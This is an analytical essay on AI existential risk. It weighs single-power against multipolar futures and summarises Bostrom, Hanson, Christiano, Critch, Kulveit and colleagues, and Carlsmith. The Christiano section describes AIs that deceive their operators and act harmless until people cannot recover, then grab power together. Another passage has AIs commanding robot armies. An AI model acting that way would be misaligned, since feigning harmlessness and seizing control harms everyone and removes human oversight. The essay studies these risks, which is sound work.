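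Even if value is fragile, one wrong goal can destroy nearly all of it only if a single optimizer with that goal controls nearly everything. If ten powers hold equal shares of the world, a mistake in one power's goal ruins a tenth of it, provided that the others can protect their shares. The loss would then be nearly total only if the other nine had made mistakes too.

### Ten value systems

Dividing power may be no safer on average than concentrating it. Suppose there are ten value systems and only one is good. A future run entirely by the good one is worth 1, and resources controlled by the others are worth nothing. Whether the ten draw lots for everything with equal odds or take a tenth each, the expected value is 0.1, assuming value is proportional to the resources the good system controls.

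If value is proportional to resources, drawing lots and dividing the resources have the same expected value. Drawing lots gives a 10 per cent chance of a value of 1, which averages 0.1, and dividing gives 0.1 for certain. The singleton changes only the spread of outcomes. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome will prefer to divide, but someone who cares only about the average has no reason to.

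The same holds if value isn't fragile. If a future run by any of the other nine systems were worth 0.8, both methods would have an expected value of 0.82, and even the worst draw would be quite good. So the fragility of value determines how bad a bad draw is, but everything depends on one draw only when there is a singleton.

The averages differ once we change the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Everything to one winner | A tenth each |
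|---|---|---|
| Value proportional to resources | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Value grows with the square root of resources | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Value grows with the square of resources | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Two systems swap resources that only the other wants | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Another system carries out a threat | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Each system spends 40 per cent of its share on defence | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The square root represents diminishing returns. If a tenth of the universe is enough for most of what makes a future good, the good system should prefer to divide the universe. The square represents increasing returns, where the best projects need enormous resources and a tenth of the universe achieves very little.

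Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, rules out both cases by how it defines value. On its scale, going from 10 to 20 per cent of the way between extinction and the best possible future is worth as much as going from 45 to 55 per cent. If great futures are rare, this has the uncomfortable result that a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed future that seems wonderful but scores only 50 per cent. Someone who finds that gamble appalling probably thinks that value has diminishing returns, and so has a reason to prefer dividing.

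Trade can increase the value of holding a tenth of all resources. Suppose the good system can use only resources near the Earth, and another system wants only distant galaxies. Each starts with a tenth of both kinds, and they swap the shares they don't need. The good system now has a fifth of everything it can use, so its value doubles to 0.2. A singleton has nobody to trade with, and MacAskill counts this among the drawbacks of a global dictatorship. He and Moorhouse think partial moral agreement combined with trade or compromise is the most likely route to a mostly great future, though only under the right conditions.

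Threats work in the other direction. Suppose another system could use 2 per cent of all resources to create something that the good system considers ten times as bad as its own projects are good. That would be worth −0.2, so the good system might give up its entire tenth of the resources to prevent it. If it refuses and the other system carries out the threat, the total is −0.1, worse than if the good system had never existed. A bad winner who owned everything would have nobody to threaten. He might still do terrible things for his own satisfaction, and MacAskill thinks that someone who becomes a global dictator is more likely than most people to be sadistic.

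The losses from conflict depend on how either arrangement comes about. Ten powers that don't trust one another may waste much of what they own on guarding it, as in the bottom row of the table. But a singleton is unlikely to be chosen by lot. It might emerge from a war or a reckless race, which would cause losses too, and the ten systems wouldn't have equal chances. If the good one refused to cheat or attack first, its chance of winning everything might be only 5 per cent, and it would do better to accept a tenth in peace.

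The example also assumes that one of the ten is good. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, perhaps none of them is, and then both columns would be zero in every row where the systems keep the peace.

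## Irreversible loss without one controller, and singletons that form late

Dividing the future among ten value systems protects the good one only if its holders can keep both their share and their values. Several writers doubt that they could. They describe futures in which no AI gets far ahead of the rest, but people still permanently lose nearly everything worth having.

### What competition rewards

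Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two such futures. Both begin when people can run as software and copy themselves as often as they can pay for the hardware. In one, these digital people gradually hand over mental tasks to specialised modules that do them better, until the economy consists of modules and nobody is conscious. In the other, minds remain conscious but give up everything that isn't economically productive. Humour, art and games may have helped our ancestors show off their health and intelligence. Software minds could prove their abilities in duller ways that use fewer resources, so those that only worked would outcompete those that still spent time on fun.

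This result could come about even if nobody wanted it. A group that tried to live differently would shrink relative to its competitors, and eventually the minds that regretted the loss would be too few to reverse it. Bostrom's remedy is a singleton. He explained in his 2005 note that it could deliberately reshape the population's "fitness function", or what earns a mind more resources and more copies. For example, it could tax minds that only work and subsidise those that also play.

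How quickly competition would eliminate fun depends on how much fun slows growth. Suppose that pure workers start with 1 per cent of all resources, and that everyone else's wealth grows at nine-tenths of the workers' rate because they spend some of it on enjoyment. The workers will hold 99 per cent after their wealth has doubled about 133 times. That takes about 2,000 years at one doubling every 15 years, or about 11 years at one a month. But 133 doublings multiply wealth by about 10⁴⁰, which is probably more growth than the universe could hold. Differences in growth could therefore produce only part of this shift. The rest would have to come from conquest or bankruptcy, and a group that can defend what it owns may be able to avoid both.

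Minds that enjoy life could also postpone enjoyment until they own the galaxies. But their values may not last that long, and if the competition never ends, there is never a good time to stop competing.

Settling space might be such a race. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who send "seeds" to other stars, grow there, and send out seeds of their own. He assumed that colonies want different things, that each decides for itself, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. After enough generations, the colonists at the front are those who do whatever it takes to stay there, because the others have fallen behind. Even a small difference in speed can leave a colony far behind, since a wave of settlement moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light reaches a galaxy a billion light years away about 12 million years before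 one moving at 89 per cent.

At the front of Hanson's colonization wave, deaths between the stars cancel out each colony's growth, so on average only one of the seeds it launches founds another colony. Colonists devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher, because a million tougher seeds are worth as much as a trillion that are half as good at getting through. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling into ash and moves on. Nobody could undo this later, because the easily used resources would be gone and a fleet that started late couldn't overtake the front.

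The loss in this model is less complete than the title suggests. The fire leaves the "slow-burning trunks" mostly untouched because they can't support the rapid growth the first colonists need. Hanson allows that a slower wave of colonists with quite different preferences might later use them. If it moved at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would cover about half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). Much of his paper is about whether such a wave could already have passed us, leaving the unused stars and the silence astronomers observe.

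Bostrom cites Hanson's model as a prediction of what would happen without a singleton. Hanson's condition is that nobody can enforce property rights in empty stars, which is equivalent only if a singleton is the only possible enforcer. The model also needs many generations for selection to act on. Crossing a billion light years in hops of a thousand light years takes a million generations, but a civilization that launches directly at distant galaxies needs very few. *Space races*, a paper hosted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes this point in reply to Hanson and suggests that competition might then favour other strategies.

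Hanson is also less gloomy than Bostrom about competition. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagined an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", who can copy themselves so cheaply that wages fall to about the cost of running a mind. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people, and they spend most of their time working. Hanson thought that most of them would still find their lives worth living. If he is right, competition would produce a strange world that still has value. He also doesn't treat the harshest outcome as inevitable, because he thinks how our descendants treat an open frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era (Hanson 2008).

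### Losing control to many AIs

In these futures, the competitors may be our own descendants, whereas Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is about AI systems that people build to work for them. He thinks failure probably won't look like one powerful machine that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He expects something closer to that only if takeoff is fast enough, in which case the same problems would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

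Christiano's story starts from the observation that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether he should. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue other goals. Police forces will reduce the number of complaints, and eventually the easiest way to do so will be to hide their failures and intimidate people who complain. Investors will own shares in ever more profitable companies, while advisers make them believe that their money is changing the world. For a while, people will notice such problems and choose better measures. Later, that job will become too complicated, and they will hand it to AIs that are themselves pursuing something measurable.

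People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano compared the AIs to 100 billion employees. Once people have delegated nearly all work to them, there is nobody else to do it, and the AIs could stop people from taking it back.

This can lead to a more violent failure if some of the AIs seek influence for themselves. Training might not remove such AIs, because it rewards good performance, and performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how common they would be. As long as people could recover from a large failure, the influence-seekers would have reason to stay useful and look harmless. But a war or a cyberattack might disrupt so many automated systems that people couldn't recover if the others failed too. Each influence-seeker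 would then gain more by grabbing what it can than by behaving well. They wouldn't need a common plan to act at the same time, just as depositors in a bank run don't need one to withdraw their money on the same day.

In the discussion under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman objected that readers might miss how the story ends, with AIs commanding robot armies that even a united humanity couldn't defeat. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year, but thought people would already have lost their last chance to prevent it. Shulman also doubted that the world would stay halfway between control and loss of control for long. He thought people would either use fairly reliable AIs to build better ones and repair the damage or, if they had lost that ability, go on to lose nearly everything.

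Shulman could, however, imagine a patchwork in which AIs take over the United States and China while Japan's robot army still obeys its government. If that patchwork were permanent, it would be an enormous loss even though no singleton had formed and some humans had kept control. Wei Dai, another participant, described a loss in which the AIs don't rebel. Groups of people settle different parts of space with the help of AIs, and each group builds its own idea of utopia. Some of these utopias are terrible.

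Christiano's influence-seekers are identifiable culprits. But in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes scenarios in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The web gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

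Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that isn't particularly sensitive to who carries out which part of it, such as a war or an economy. If one company in the web refuses to drain a river, another takes over its customers, so correcting one AI's goals achieves very little. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, explained that market structure accounts for such a failure better than the behaviour of particular firms does. He would ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation applies and whether unions exist.

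A sceptic could object that the owners need not lose out. If a company's AI fully serves its shareholders, it can compete as hard as any other and then spend the profits on what they want, including clean water. It could also lobby for a law that protects rivers everywhere. So Critch's story works only if the AIs don't fully serve their owners or the owners can't agree on such a law in time. The second is plausible, since governments have known for decades that carbon dioxide warms the climate and their countries still emit it. People who own no shares would have little protection even if the AIs fully served their shareholders.

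*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains why politics might stop protecting such people. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AIs can fill those roles, institutions can prosper without most people, and votes may not be enough to keep those institutions serving them. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others. People without wages have less money to spend on politics, and a government that no longer depends on taxes from wages has less reason to listen to them. People then can't recover their influence, because they would need influence to do so. All of this can happen without any AI rebelling or even wanting power.

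*Liberalism Forever* (2026) counts this paper among a body of work that neglects institutions, which can steer societies away from disaster as well as towards it. The objection is fair against anyone who treats disempowerment as inevitable. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have kept substantial benefits in many democracies because they vote. But no democracy has yet had a government that could manage without any of its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs.

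Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021, turns the worry into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. People will be able to build AIs that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works (65 per cent).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent).
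3. Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (40 per cent).
4. Some of these AIs will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. This will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40 per cent).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate, to more than 10 per cent according to Bales and colleagues. None of the premises mentions a singleton. The fifth covers power-seeking "in aggregate", whether by one AI or thousands. It also includes permanence, whereas the classic argument derives much of the permanence from a singleton. Someone who thinks rival AIs would usually keep each other in check can lower the probability of the fifth premise without changing the others. Halving it cuts the original total to about 2.6 per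 cent.

Only Critch's stories end in extinction by design, and the authors' arguments point to quite different remedies.

| Argument | What happens to people | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2004 | Joyless or unconscious successors replace them | Control over which minds multiply |
| Hanson, 1998 | Their descendants survive, with values suited to the race | Enforceable claims to empty stars |
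| *What failure looks like*, measurable goals | They survive at first but lose their influence | AIs that pursue what people really want |
| *What failure looks like*, influence-seekers | They lose all control, amid much destruction | Reliable ways to detect such AIs, or less dependence on them |
| Critch, 2021 | They die out | Rules that bind every company |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | They lose their influence and might later die out | Institutions that serve people they don't need |
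| Carlsmith, 2021 | They lose power permanently, whether or not they survive | The failure of any one premise |

### One power, eventually

A world that starts with many powers may later come under one. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form, a prediction he calls the singleton hypothesis. His reasoning is partly historical. People have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and regional alliances, and if the trend continues, it ends with one organisation.

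That trend is clear over ten thousand years but less so over the past century. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. The last step would also differ from the earlier ones, because chiefdoms and states often joined together to resist a neighbour, and a world government would have no neighbours on Earth. Bostrom suggests that a catastrophe might supply the motive, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, though neither came close to being a singleton. He also thinks better surveillance and lie detection would help a singleton to form, while cryptography might hinder one that relied on central control.

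The hypothesis is more persuasive if a singleton, once formed, never ends. Hoffman assumes this in *Paths to singleton*, so a world of many powers can become a singleton but not the reverse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) argues that a computer is unlikely to lose power to a rebellion because, unlike a human king, it can reprogram its servants to want to obey. The essay concludes that even a slow takeoff that begins with a balance of power will probably end in a singleton, either because one faction conquers the rest or because they reach a stable agreement.

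If a singleton has a 1 per cent chance of forming each century, and singletons never end, one will almost certainly form eventually. If singletons also have a 1 per cent chance of breaking up each century, the world will have one only about half the time in the long run. The chance of forming may also change. If it fell fast enough, perhaps because people or AIs had settled distant stars that no central power could easily control, a singleton might never form.

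In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how a singleton might form after a transition that produced several powers. One route is a second leap in technology. If the first machine minds were emulations of human brains, someone might later build a far more capable artificial intelligence and gain the decisive advantage that nobody had before. Another route is the growth of very large groups of copies, which can trust one another if they share a goal and so need to do little to prevent cheating. The powers might also unite by treaty.

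A second leap would need the same support as the first. Its leader would have to pull away faster than others could copy it, and the others would already have been through one transition and would have very capable advisers. Groups of copies stay united only if no copy's goals refer to itself. A group that grew very large might frighten all the others into an alliance. These routes remain possible, but the case for them still needs evidence about timing and motives.

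### Whose goals would win

Rival AIs could also merge. Hoffman suggests that a weaker AI might surrender if the stronger one changed its goals in return. If the weaker AI held 30 per cent of their combined resources, the stronger one might agree to spend between 0 and 30 per cent of the total on the weaker one's goals.

The alternative to a merger is war, which wastes resources. Suppose two AIs share 100 units of resources, a war would destroy a fifth of them, and the weaker AI would have a 30% chance of winning. The stronger AI can expect 56 units from fighting (0.7 × 80) and the weaker can expect 24 (0.3 × 80). If both value resources in proportion to their amount, both would prefer a merger that devotes between 24 and 44 units to the weaker AI's goals. A good bargainer might therefore get more than Hoffman's range allows.

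People also have reason to avoid destructive wars, but they fight them anyway. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this is partly because each side may bluff about its strength and neither can be sure the other will keep its word. An AI that had really changed its goals would not want to break the agreement, but its partner would need to check that the change was genuine and that no unaltered copy was hidden.

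In the same discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai pointed out two dangers of easy mergers. Merged companies might be so much more productive that some countries would let one AI run their whole economy. That AI could eventually gain a decisive advantage and turn on people. AIs might also fix their goals early because fixed goals are easier to combine, and so lock in a poor version of human values.

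None of these routes favours the first superintelligence just because it came first. Suppose it holds 15 per cent of all resources and then enters a long series of fair contests, in which nobody gains or loses on average, until one power is left. Its chance of being that power is 15 per cent. If the powers instead merge and weight their goals by resources, the resulting singleton devotes 15 per cent of its effort to the first AI's goals. The first AI does better if large powers tend to beat small ones and its head start has made it large, but anyone relying on this has to show that it would be large, because a head start doesn't guarantee it. An AI that didn't exist during the first leap in technology might win the second, and we can't tell from a trend towards larger organizations whose goals they will serve.

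People would influence a merger or a treaty only if they still had something to bargain with. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the years leading up to it, people might have very little. A late singleton could then make their weakness permanent, when they might otherwise have had some chance of reversing it.

### The danger and the cure

In the classic argument, people can't correct a mistake because an AI singleton stops them, whereas in Bostrom's evolutionary futures they can't because there is no singleton to make everyone change course together. Both arguments depend on a singleton's power to enforce its decisions. But the dangerous singleton forms around an AI whose goals nobody has managed to get right, while the one proposed as a remedy for competition has good goals, or is at least accountable to those who live under it.

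In his 2005 note, Bostrom recommends one singleton as protection against another. He worries that a state, an elite group or a single person might use a technological lead to take enormous amounts of resources for itself, perhaps forming a singleton. A singleton created beforehand, he writes, could have shared the benefits more fairly. But he warns that trying to create one by force could be costly and dangerous while others still have significant power.

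The fact that a good singleton would solve a problem doesn't make a good one likely, and even a strong argument that some singleton will form doesn't show what its goals would be. A singleton might also form too late. If competition had already removed art and friendship, the minds that won would be the ones to create the singleton, and they would have no wish to bring either back.

People might get the benefits of coordination without a singleton. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* lists world government alongside strong global coordination and defensive advantage as measures that could let humanity choose its future deliberately. With a strong enough defence, a community could play music while its neighbours worked and still be safe from them. Coordination can also be limited to one problem. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, practically every country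 agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government to enforce it. This was relatively easy because few companies made the chemicals and they could develop substitutes. It would be much harder to agree on how fast minds may copy themselves or who owns the stars.
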